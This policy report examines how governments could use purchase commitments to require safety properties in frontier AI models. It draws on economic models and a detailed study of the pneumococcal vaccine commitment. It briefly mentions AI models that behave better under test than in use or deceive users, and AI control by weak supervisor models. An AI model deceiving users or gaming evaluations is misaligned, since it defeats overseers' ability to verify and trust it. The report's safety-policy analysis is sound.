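# Using government purchase commitments to require safety properties in frontier AI models

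## What a purchase commitment is and what it could ask of an AI developer

A purchase commitment is a buyer's promise, made before a product exists or qualifies, to buy it if it meets stated conditions. The best-known examples come from global health, where in 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. A government that expects to spend heavily on AI could similarly announce safety requirements for models and promise to buy models that meet them. Developers would then know, while still building a model, that they would have a customer if it met the requirements.

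### Models, safety properties, evaluation and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones are released. Legislators have turned to computing power for a firmer definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. The law puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

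A count of operations is easy to write into a contract, but it measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, a government that copied California's threshold into its purchasing terms could leave out some of the models it meant to cover. The frontier could also be defined by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of his company, Anthropic, and considered loss as a basis for limits on AI development. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Defining the frontier by direct tests of capability avoids both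 problems but takes more work, because somebody has to choose the tests and keep them up to date.

A safety property is a feature of a model, or of its developer's practice, that lowers the chance of serious harm. One example is resistance to misuse, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon even when the user tries to trick the model. Another is protection against theft of the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies that file has the model and can strip out its safeguards. A buyer can check for resistance to misuse by using the model, but can't check protection against theft that way, because it depends on the developer's computers, buildings and staff.

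An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Access means what the tester may see and use, which limits what the evaluation can find. Testers with the least access get the same product as any paying customer. With more access, they might try a version without safeguards, examine a model before its release (pre-release access), or read internal records and interview staff.

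### Five ways to spend public money on a technology

Economists who study innovation distinguish push funding from pull funding. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for effort whether or not it produces anything useful. Pull funding pays only for a verified result, so the funder pays nothing if nobody succeeds. The Center for Global Development, a research institute that promotes pull funding, argues that it suits cases where the funder knows what it needs but not who can best supply it.

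In ordinary procurement, the state buys something that is already on the market or that a supplier can put together by known methods. In 2026, for example, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted more cloud computing for the AI Research Resource, a pool of public computers for researchers and small firms. DSIT set out to hire a single provider through a two-stage competition among suppliers on an existing government framework, a list of pre-approved firms.

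In an advance purchase agreement, the state promises to buy from one named supplier before the product is ready. Many governments signed such agreements with vaccine makers during the COVID-19 pandemic, before trials had finished. They often paid part of the price up front and accepted that they might lose it, so these deals also included some push funding.

CGD defines an advance market commitment (AMC) as a guarantee to subsidise or purchase a future product that meets requirements set beforehand, "from any qualifying supplier". The list of requirements is called the target product profile, and the funder usually also guarantees a price or a subsidy. AMCs remain rare. A group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe has pledged $1.8 billion to permanently remove carbon from the atmosphere, but only a handful of others have followed the pneumococcal commitment. CGD attributes this to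 the large sums required, the time it takes to design the rules and a shortage of institutions able to run them.

Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) buys research and development. The state pays several competing firms to work on the same problem and drops the weaker ones at the end of each stage. Any later purchase of the finished product is a separate decision. Britain has a related programme for AI start-ups, Sovereign AI's *Procurement* scheme, in which the state pays small firms to develop new AI capabilities for problems that government sets. The first competitions covered health service productivity, computing efficiency, defence technology and security testing for AI agents, according to Eastern Eye. The scheme started with up to £100 million and had grown to £180 million by December 2026, when the first two firms won contracts. Winners keep their intellectual property, according to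 *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026).

A prize pays for a result, and the sponsor does not have to buy anything afterwards. One design on CGD's list would pay $30 million to $50 million for each existing drug repurposed against a neglected disease.

Three questions tell the instruments apart: when the state commits, who may qualify, and what triggers payment.

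| Instrument | When the state commits | Who may qualify | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | At signature, usually for something that already exists | Bidders in the tender | Delivery |
| Advance purchase agreement | Before the product is ready | One named supplier | Delivery of a qualifying product, often with part of the price up front |
| Advance market commitment | Before the product is ready | Any supplier whose product meets the published specification | Sale of a qualifying product |
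| Pre-commercial procurement | At the start of the research, and for the research only | The firms that the state selects for each stage | Completion of each stage's work |
| Prize | Before the result exists | Anyone within the rules | Proof of the result |

Only the advance purchase agreement and the AMC are purchase commitments in the full sense. In PCP, the state promises research money early but does not promise to buy the product. With a prize, it promises money early and buys nothing. For this report, the most important difference between all four and ordinary procurement is that the state commits money while the supplier can still change what it is making.

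### Four kinds of condition

The specification for a vaccine or a chip mostly describes the product. A government buying AI could set conditions on both the product and the developer's conduct. The possible conditions fall into four kinds.

Some requirements concern how the model behaves. For example, the contract might require that expert testers be unable to get usable instructions for a biological weapon from the model within a fixed number of hours. This kind of requirement comes closest to the efficacy threshold in a vaccine commitment, since the buyer can test the finished product and accept or reject it.

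Other requirements concern how the developer builds and secures the model. A government could, for example, require the developer to protect the weights against a well-funded criminal group from the first day of training. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework of technical and organisational measures against catastrophic risk, but it leaves much of the framework's content to them. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes its approach as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. A buyer could insist on particular measures, but unlike the law, its terms would bind only the firms that wanted the sale.

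A condition on testing requires the developer to run certain evaluations on the model and report the results. For example, the developer might have to test whether the model can break into a company network, and finish the test a month before release. This is a weaker demand than a condition on behaviour, because a developer that ran the test and reported the results to the buyer would comply even if the model proved alarmingly good at breaking into networks.

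The remaining kind sets who may inspect the model and the company, and on what terms. Those terms can determine how useful an inspection is to everyone else. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions on risk freely, but also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. A government could negotiate these points before buying anything, and might ask that its own experts see the unredacted version.

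Developers sometimes offer such access unprompted. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. A company can drop a voluntary plan when it becomes inconvenient, but if a contract required the access, the company would lose the sale by withdrawing it.

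The four kinds also differ in when a developer has to act, so a promise made in advance might achieve something that ordinary procurement can't. A developer can often improve a model's refusals late, after a customer complains, but it can't protect weights that somebody already copied during training or let an inspector watch a training run that has ended. A government that sets its requirements after release can at best apply them to the next model.

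### Three borderline cases

Britain has already used an AMC in the AI industry, for chips. In November 2025 the government offered to be the "first customer" for British hardware start-ups and backed the offer with up to £100 million (*AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), that the state would buy chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. In June 2026 the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million and limited it to inference chips, which run AI models after training. Ministers planned to award the money that summer but did so in December, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with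 over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million for three British firms, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The chips should go live in early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

This is a purchase commitment because the state promised the money well before the chips were in service. The rules on who may qualify make it harder to say which kind. The official definition, in the notes to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, refers to binding commitments and specifications agreed in advance, and the offer was to companies whose hardware outperforms the current state of the art. Those terms fit an advance market commitment (AMC). But the state has now chosen three companies, whose products it says are still being brought to market, and has allotted nearly all of the £150 million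 to them. A fourth firm that beat the benchmark next year would have to seek funding from a further £250 million that the government has set aside for specialised chips. The scheme therefore began as an AMC but is now close to three advance purchase agreements. The state's own venture fund had also invested in two of the three winners, OLIX and Fractile, in the months before the award.

Britain has shown that a government can make an advance promise to AI suppliers and get as far as signing contracts about a year after first announcing it. But this is not a precedent for buying safety, because the published test is performance, and a faster chip will run a dangerous model as well as a harmless one. The hardware plan does mention setting security expectations for the systems that government buys, and it allocates £18 million to a separate research programme on secure hardware, but the announcements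 of the commitment attach no safety condition to the money.

Developers already give government experts access to their models under testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. An inspection condition would require this kind of access, but under these agreements the government buys nothing. The agreements weaken the case for paying for access, because they suggest that a state can get some of it for free. A purchase commitment would have to secure more than developers already volunteer, or make it harder for them to stop giving access.

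Military prototype contracts, such as the one the Pentagon signed with Anthropic in 2025, let the armed forces pay a company to adapt and try out a technology without the full procedure of a normal purchase. The buyer can also negotiate terms of use. But the Anthropic contract is not a purchase commitment, because the company had already built its Claude models for other customers without any promise from the Pentagon.

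### The question of influence

A government can attach conditions to a purchase commitment without changing how developers build AI. If a developer already meets the conditions, or can easily meet them in a special version for government customers, the commitment only determines which finished model the government buys. It has a larger effect if it leads the developer to train its model differently, secure it better or let inspectors examine it.

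Even for chips, it is hard to tell whether a purchase commitment changed what a company built. Fractile raised £165 million from investors in May 2026, according to the UK government's hardware plan, which is more than the entire commitment that Fractile now shares with two other firms. The company may have built the same chip without the state, or investors may have been more willing to invest because the government had promised six months earlier to be a customer. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The same uncertainty applies to frontier models, so the question for what follows is whether a promise to buy can change how a developer makes a model, or only which finished model the government buys.

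## The argument for paying for safety in advance

The argument that a promise to buy can change how developers build frontier models has six premises. If any of them is false, the argument fails, and how it fails depends on which premise is false.

1. Developers supply less safety than the public needs, because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay them. This would be false if ordinary customers already demanded enough safety, or if the law already required it.
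2. A government can describe the safety it wants precisely enough for a contract. It can't if a model could meet every written requirement and still be dangerous.
3. The government can check that it got what it asked for. That becomes doubtful if models behave better in tests than in use, or if developers can refuse testers the access they need.
4. Developers believe that the government will keep its promise. They have little reason to if the next minister can cancel the programme cheaply.
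5. The government would buy enough to matter to a developer. A company with very large commercial revenue might find that the contract is not worth the trouble of qualifying for it.
6. The safety property reaches the models that everyone uses. If developers can build a safer version for government and leave the public one as it was, the commitment protects government offices and few others.

### Why developers might undersupply safety

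Businesses that buy AI models do pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies invest in safety themselves. Competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does its safety work before it negotiates its fees, and the agencies keep part of the value that the work created.

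Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The market is likely to handle catastrophes worse, because most of the victims would not be customers of the company responsible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models catastrophes. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one developer would destroy the business of all of them, but each counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to advance. Each also wants to be first, because the leader is more likely to win the market.

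In Gan's main example, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if they all followed the rule that was jointly best. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took several of the inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

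Gan's results support the premise that developers undersupply safety, but also suggest that a government could easily pay for the wrong thing. In the main example, developers use 5% of their computing power for safety research. Raising that to 25% at every developer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. A commitment that bought only more safety work would therefore leave most of the danger. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each developer still gains as much by going faster.

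Gan also finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because the others slow down only partially. This is a reason to prefer an advance market commitment, which any developer can qualify for, to an advance purchase agreement with a single developer. An advance market commitment would still bind only the developers that want the money.

### Hold-up and the commitment that cures it

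The economic argument for purchase commitments comes from work on vaccines. CGD lists four reasons why markets undersupply useful inventions: the benefits spill over to people who don't buy the product, rivals copy it, large buyers bargain the price down, and political pressure limits what the inventor can charge. It estimates that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

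Of the four problems, the spillover of benefits matters most for AI safety. Economists designed the advance market commitment largely to deal with another, the bargaining power of large buyers. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine* for diseases such as malaria. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that, under the proposal, donors would top up the price of a qualifying vaccine only if the manufacturer agreed to charge close to its production cost.

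Suppose a firm could spend $100 million developing a product that is worth $150 million to its only buyer and costs almost nothing to make. Both sides could gain. But once the firm has spent the money, it has nobody else to sell to, and the buyer knows it. If they bargain as equals and split the $150 million, the firm gets $75 million and loses $25 million overall. A firm that foresees this will not develop the product. Economists use the term "hold-up" for this problem, in which one party exploits the fact that the other has already made an investment it cannot recover.

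Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, work out how much investment is lost this way. In their model a donor buys vaccines for a poor country from a single firm, and the two bargain over the price after the firm has built its factory. Without a commitment, the firm keeps adding capacity until

P(Q) = c + κ/β

Here P(Q) is the most the donor would pay for one more dose when the factory can make Q doses, c is the cost of producing a dose, and κ is the cost of the capacity needed to make it. The firm's bargaining power, β, is the share of the gains it can secure, between 0 and 1. If the donor owned the factory, it would build until P(Q) equalled c + κ. A firm with β = 1/2 behaves as though capacity cost twice as much, and so builds a smaller factory. As its bargaining power approaches zero, it builds nothing.

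The solution is for the donor to irrevocably commit the money before the firm invests. In the model, the donor pays into an escrow account that can be used only for the vaccine. If the donor could recover whatever it didn't spend, each dollar paid to the firm would be a dollar lost to the donor, so it would bargain just as hard as before and the firm would have no more reason to invest.

A government could not hold up a frontier developer in the same way, because the developer can sell its model to millions of other customers. The risk is limited to things only the government would pay for. For example, commercial customers are unlikely to pay extra for a room where inspectors can read the company's internal records, so a developer that built one on a vague promise would face the same risk as the vaccine firm. For safety work that has other buyers, the case for a commitment depends on the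 spillover of benefits, and the risk of hold-up adds little.

### How the payment should work

A believable promise can still fail if it pays in the wrong way. The simplest design is a fund that adds a fixed subsidy to the price of each vaccine dose until the money runs out. Suppose a $1 billion fund pays $5 a dose. A firm that can make 100 million doses a year will empty the fund in about two years, while a firm that can make 20 million will need ten or more. Because the money left in escrow earns interest, the slower firm's subsidy is worth just as much in the end, and that firm has saved the cost of a larger factory. Kremer and colleagues prove that for a single supplier this design adds no incentive to build capacity.

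Their remedy is to tie a firm's share of the fund to the amount it commits to supply. The pneumococcal commitment worked this way. The donors expected countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that committed to supplying 30 million a year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. A stricter contract would pay only for a stated capacity and leave the firm no choice about how much to build.

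In AI, the closest equivalent to capacity is how widely a developer applies the safety property. If a government paid a fixed sum for any model that passed its tests, a developer could collect the full sum by qualifying one model for one customer. To get the property into the developer's other products, the government would have to base the payment on how many of them had it.

The right design also depends on how far along the product is. When donors made the pneumococcal pledge, suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials, so the donors could describe what they wanted and the main remaining task was building factories. If nobody has invented the product, the fund has to cover the research as well, and the total on offer matters more than the payment schedule. Even the plain per-dose subsidy can work then, because a firm gets paid only if it invents the product. The donor may also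 find it easier to agree a price for a distant product, since neither side yet knows what it will cost to make. A firm with a nearly finished product knows its costs better than the donor does and can hold out for more.

Nobody can describe well in advance a product that is still far from being developed, so a firm might meet the written specification with something useless. The donor is not a reliable judge of whether the product is useful, because once the money is locked in escrow, donor and firm both do better by completing a useless purchase and splitting the fund. Kremer and colleagues therefore want a "kill switch", which requires the country that receives the vaccine to pay a small part of the price. A country gains nothing from a useless vaccine, so it will refuse to pay even a little, and without its payment there is no subsidy.

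Some safety properties are near products in this sense. Security engineers already know many ways to protect model weights, so a government would mostly be paying developers to apply known methods more thoroughly. A reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users is a distant product, for which the government would need some equivalent of the kill switch.

Having the buyer pay part of the price, as in the vaccine version, would not be enough. That payment works for vaccines because the buying country's own people get the benefit. An agency that paid part of the price from its own budget would probably turn down a model that passed the safety tests by refusing half of its questions, but only because the model was useless, and a dangerous model can be very useful. If the danger falls on people outside the agency, the agency has no more reason to care about it than any other customer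 does.

Political pressure may lead governments to favour products that are close to market. Kremer and colleagues point out that firms with something almost ready to sell have the strongest reason to lobby, and that they may lobby for a specification that includes their own approach and excludes their rivals'. An AI developer would benefit most from a specification that its current model already met. For products further from market, Kremer and colleagues see pull funding as a supplement to research grants, not a replacement.

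### When a developer would accept

Whatever the design, a developer will take part only if it expects to gain. Leaving out some complications, it accepts if

(probability that the government keeps its promise) × (profit margin) × (annual purchases) × (years) ≥ (fixed cost of compliance) + (profit lost to delay)

The left side is the profit the developer can expect from the government's purchases. Fixed costs include extra staff, secure buildings and evaluations. The delay is the extra time the requirements add before the developer can release its model.

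In a hypothetical case, a government promises to buy $1 billion of AI services a year for three years. The developer makes a 50% margin and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the government will keep its promise, so the expected profit is $1.2 billion (0.8 × 0.5 × $1 billion × 3). Compliance would cost $200 million and delay a model by 30 days. The model would earn $20 billion in profit a year, so the delay would cost about $1.64 billion. The total cost of $1.84 billion exceeds the expected profit, and the developer declines. With a 10-day delay, the total would be about $0.75 billion and the developer would accept. The developer would break even at a delay of about 18 days.

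In this example the delay costs far more than the compliance work. A more credible promise would not make up the difference, because even if the developer were certain of being paid, the commitment would be worth only $1.5 billion, less than the cost of a 30-day delay. The government would have to buy about $1.54 billion a year if the odds of payment stayed the same, or find a way to test the model faster.

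The calculation assumes that delayed sales are lost. If half the customers waited instead, the 30-day delay would cost about $0.82 billion, and the developer would accept. But customers who went to a rival during the delay might stay there, and the developer would keep losing sales after the release. The contest for leadership that Gan describes is a reason to expect some of these lasting losses.

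The federal government is planning something close to a 30-day wait. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to set up a framework for the secure deployment of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). The framework is voluntary and gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If the examination delayed every release by the full 30 days, a developer would bear the cost of the delay about seven times a year. Each delay would cost less than the example suggests, though, because the previous model would stay on sale. If the government could run its tests while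 the developer was still preparing the launch, there might be no delay.

Two further adjustments reduce what a commitment is worth. First, only purchases that the government would not have made anyway should count on the left side, since a developer that expects the sale regardless gains nothing from the promise. Second, a commitment is worth less if the law already requires what it asks for. Mintz reports that Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. A developer that already has to pay for an audit would accept a similar contract condition at little extra cost, but the government would get little for its money.

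A government won't know these figures when it sets its terms, because developers know their own costs and have reason to exaggerate them. Kremer and colleagues argue that a vaccine buyer should lean towards paying too much, because overpaying wastes some money but children go without vaccines if the firms refuse. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 a dose was better than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the firms would refuse the lower price. The same reasoning would apply to AI if the safety property were worth far more than it cost, but that is harder to establish for a security measure than for a vaccine with trial results.

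### Who has proposed it

In 2025 and 2026, several writers and organisations proposed pull funding for AI safety. Most of them want philanthropists to provide the money, and most want to buy tools for safety work, not frontier models. One reason for the interest is that the AI boom has made many potential donors rich. CGD thinks it could lead to between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending. CGD's list of commitments for these donors totals $10 billion to $12 billion and ranges from antiviral drugs to a vaccine that would cut methane from livestock, but it includes nothing on AI safety.

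The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to life sciences and to making society more resilient to AI. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests that the foundation offer advance market commitments for research advances made with AI. It also proposes a reinsurer to cover commercial insurers against AI disasters. Other writers on philanthropy have suggested that donors top up the price of audit services, interpretability tools and secure computing clusters that meet a published specification. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs.

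In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney thinks that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily check the result. He considers hardware that verifies how AI chips are being used the most promising candidate for this kind of funding. The AI Futures Project wants to retrofit data centres so that their chips can run models but not train them, and Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of the devices needed. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* instead recommends push funding for similar technology, through a publicly backed research programme.

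Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution, even to a narrow part of the problem, in enough detail for a technical prize. If the conditions are badly written, competitors will meet them without solving the problem. A sponsor could instead offer billions of dollars and let a diverse panel of safety researchers decide whether somebody had solved alignment, but Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. He is more hopeful about AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it has bad goals. A sponsor could pay for a supervisor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a stated reliability and within a stated computing budget.

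One reader replied with a scheme that needs no specification. Each year, each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a particular earlier year. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, so the scheme would cost $1 billion in all. The reader concedes that everything would depend on who sat on the juries. The scheme may be good enough for a researcher who would have done the work anyway. But a company deciding whether to hold back a model that earns billions would have to guess what several future juries will admire, and would probably consider payment unlikely.

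Another reader disputed Delaney's claim that prizes suit funders with fast-growing investments, who can pay later out of larger fortunes. If competitors could earn the same returns, a later payment is worth correspondingly less to them. This objection also weakens the hypothetical case above, which valued a dollar in the third year the same as a dollar today. If the developer discounts future money at 30% a year and the government pays at the end of each year, the promise is worth about $0.73 billion, and the developer would turn down even the 10-day delay.

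Only a few proposals involve government purchasing. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that procurement standards could require companies to meet set benchmarks for risk assessment before they gain access to new markets and contracts. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to screen frontier models for security threats before release and withhold government contracts from those that failed, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because the abilities of today's systems come from a combination of models, supporting software and computing power. The review would be a condition on ordinary purchases, so passing it would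 make a developer eligible for contracts without guaranteeing any.

The proposal closest to a government purchase commitment for safer models is the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It recommends that the US government support interpretability research through advance market commitments and other methods, and act as a first buyer of interpretability tools. Separately, it asks agencies to prefer more interpretable models when they buy AI for high-stakes work, for example by counting the lack of understanding of a model's inner workings as part of its cost. This preference would require a ranking of interpretability efforts, which the memo acknowledges is currently hard to define. The memo gives no purchase volume, price or duration, so a developer could not yet work out whether a more interpretable model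 would pay for itself.

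## What vaccine purchase commitments achieved

The pneumococcal vaccine commitment gave manufacturers a price, a volume and a duration, all of which the American memo on interpretability omits. It also ran long enough that outside evaluators have studied it three times.

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Wyeth, an American drug company, had sold a vaccine for infants since 2000. It protected against seven of the bacterium's roughly 90 strains (serotypes), but not against serotypes 1 and 5, which are common in Africa and Asia. Snyder, Begor and Berndt show in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011) that Wyeth's vaccine took nine years to reach any country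 poor enough for help from Gavi, the international alliance that finances vaccines for low-income countries.

The pilot's designers chose pneumococcus over malaria, which had no vaccine yet, because pneumococcus killed many children and they could expect quick results. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) already had a vaccine against ten serotypes in late-stage trials, and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, had one against thirteen.

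### The contract

In February 2007, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the parties signed the legal agreements in June 2009. Gavi ran the programme and UNICEF signed the supply contracts. The World Bank held the donors' payments and put their pledges on its own balance sheet, so manufacturers did not have to trust six donors to pay.

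Each manufacturer promised to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, and its share of the fund was proportional to that number. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi expected to need, which secured each of them $225 million. The fund paid this money as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, which covered about 64 million doses per company.

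Each firm would therefore receive $7 a dose for a little over two years of full supply, and at most $3.50 a dose for the remaining 236 million. If Gavi bought every dose offered and paid the full $3.50 for the remaining doses, each firm would receive $1.275 billion over the decade.

The donors had legally committed less than a fifth of that revenue. The rest depended on Gavi's general budget and small payments from the countries, and Gavi was free to buy less than the firms had promised to supply. UNICEF guaranteed to buy 20% of the promised doses in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, but those guarantees came to only 6% of the value of the contracts, according to Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned.

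It is unclear whether such small guarantees made any difference. Snyder and colleagues simulated a market in which demand was equally likely to be zero or 200 million doses a year. The simulated manufacturer supplied nothing until they added guarantees of this size, and then it supplied the full amount. But GSK and Pfizer told Dalberg that the guarantees were too small to affect their decisions.

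The same simulations suggest that the proportional rule matters most when there is little competition. With a single manufacturer and certain demand, the rule produced 200 million doses a year, while a fund without it produced 55 million. With three manufacturers, both designs reached 200 million because the firms had to race each other for the money.

### How a vaccine qualified

WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* contained thirteen mandatory requirements. A vaccine had to include serotypes 1, 5 and 14, and its serotypes had to account for at least 60% of invasive infections in the target region. It had to work in no more than three doses in the first year of life, with the first at six weeks or earlier, and keep for two years in a refrigerator.

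The 60% threshold was based on clinical trials, according to the supplement to the profile, Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*. In The Gambia, a trial vaccine had halved invasive pneumococcal disease and reduced child deaths from all causes by 16%. An analysis of all available trials put the vaccines' efficacy at 88% against the serotypes they contained. To halve the disease, a vaccine with that efficacy must cover 57% of infections (0.50 ÷ 0.88). A vaccine that covered 60% should therefore save at least as many lives as the one in The Gambia. Manufacturers could reach 60% with six or seven serotypes, which kept the vaccine simple enough for more of them to compete.

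Each manufacturer had to show that its vaccine produced an immune response no worse than that of a licensed vaccine, but did not have to run another trial that counted deaths. Earlier trials had linked protection to an antibody concentration of 0.35 micrograms per millilitre of blood a month after the third dose, so a blood test could replace years of counting sick children.

The supplement required every criterion to be "unequivocal and measurable". It also protected manufacturers by allowing the programme's assessors to loosen the criteria later but not tighten them.

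Two bodies certified the vaccines. WHO first checked them through prequalification, its existing procedure for vaccines that UN agencies buy. An Independent Assessment Committee, set up for the programme, then checked the remaining criteria, including the serotypes. Gavi records that GSK's first vaccine passed WHO's check on 19 March 2010 and the committee's on 16 April. Pfizer's passed both within four days that August. The committee's decisions were unanimous, including those on new versions from the two firms in 2016 and 2017.

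Certification still involved judgement, because a vaccine might produce a stronger response than its rival to some serotypes and a weaker one to others. At its first meeting, the committee agreed that it was difficult to decide whether a vaccine against many serotypes was "no worse" than another, and left the decision to WHO, according to the minutes in Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Meeting* (2008).

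The written criteria also missed a practical problem. GSK supplied its vaccine in a two-dose vial without preservative, which health workers had to throw away at the end of a session. The vial complied with the profile, but earlier vials of this kind had contained freeze-dried powder, which staff could easily recognise, and GSK's contained liquid. WHO worried that staff would confuse it with vials they could safely keep, and asked GSK for a year-long field survey in Kenya. Dalberg reports that this was partly why other countries introduced the vaccine nearly a year late. GSK complained that it had raised the vial with WHO in 2007 and got no clear answer until 2009.

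The profile had little influence on what GSK and Pfizer made. WHO's advisers approved it only in 2007, after Pfizer's vaccine had entered human trials in 2004 and GSK had begun its final-stage trials in 2005. Manufacturers in India found the profile more useful, as a guide to which serotypes to include, although one executive told Dalberg that the vaccines already on the market had set the target anyway.

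The experts could not write a complete profile for a less mature technology. Some firms were working on vaccines made from proteins that nearly all pneumococcal strains share, which might remove the need to target serotypes one by one. Nobody had yet standardised the tests that would show whether such a vaccine worked, so the experts left these vaccines eligible in principle and postponed their criteria.

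### Faster rollout, but no faster research

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the new vaccines, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 countries were getting all three doses, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues put the number of lives saved at 700,000.

The vaccine produced those results, and some of them would have happened without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's contribution, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine first went on sale, they divided coverage in the 73 countries by worldwide coverage. Pneumococcal coverage in the 73 countries caught up with the world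 average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did.

To estimate how many children the difference would have affected, they multiplied each year's gap between the two ratios by world pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in the 73 countries. The annual figures add up to 67 million infants who would have missed the vaccine if its rollout had been as slow as the rotavirus vaccine's. At three doses per infant and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the loss would have been more than 12 million years of healthy life.

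The comparison depends on rotavirus vaccine being a suitable benchmark. Kremer and colleagues considered six vaccines and gave reasons for rejecting the others. For example, they rejected HPV vaccine because girls receive it at an older age, which slows its rollout anyway. But Snyder and colleagues had already warned that a shift in funding priorities and early doubts about safety in developing countries might have held back rotavirus vaccine. If so, the comparison overstates the commitment's effect. Kremer and his two coauthors also disclose that they helped design the commitment.

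The overall effect of the vaccine purchase programme is unknown, because nobody knows whether or when firms would have developed the vaccines without it, what prices they would have charged, or how much donors would have spent on research grants instead. One argument for the programme is that vaccination cost only $83 per year of healthy life gained at the initial prices, so even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the money.

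The pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases including diphtheria and tetanus, makes the commitment look less necessary. In 2003 Gavi forecast, without a legal guarantee, that it would buy 65 million doses by 2010. UNICEF ordered 170 million doses for 2011, and six manufacturers had qualified to supply the vaccine, although two later lost their certification. Dalberg attributes this to Gavi's reputation as a buyer. However, the pentavalent vaccine was easier to make than the pneumococcal one, and its supply grew more slowly.

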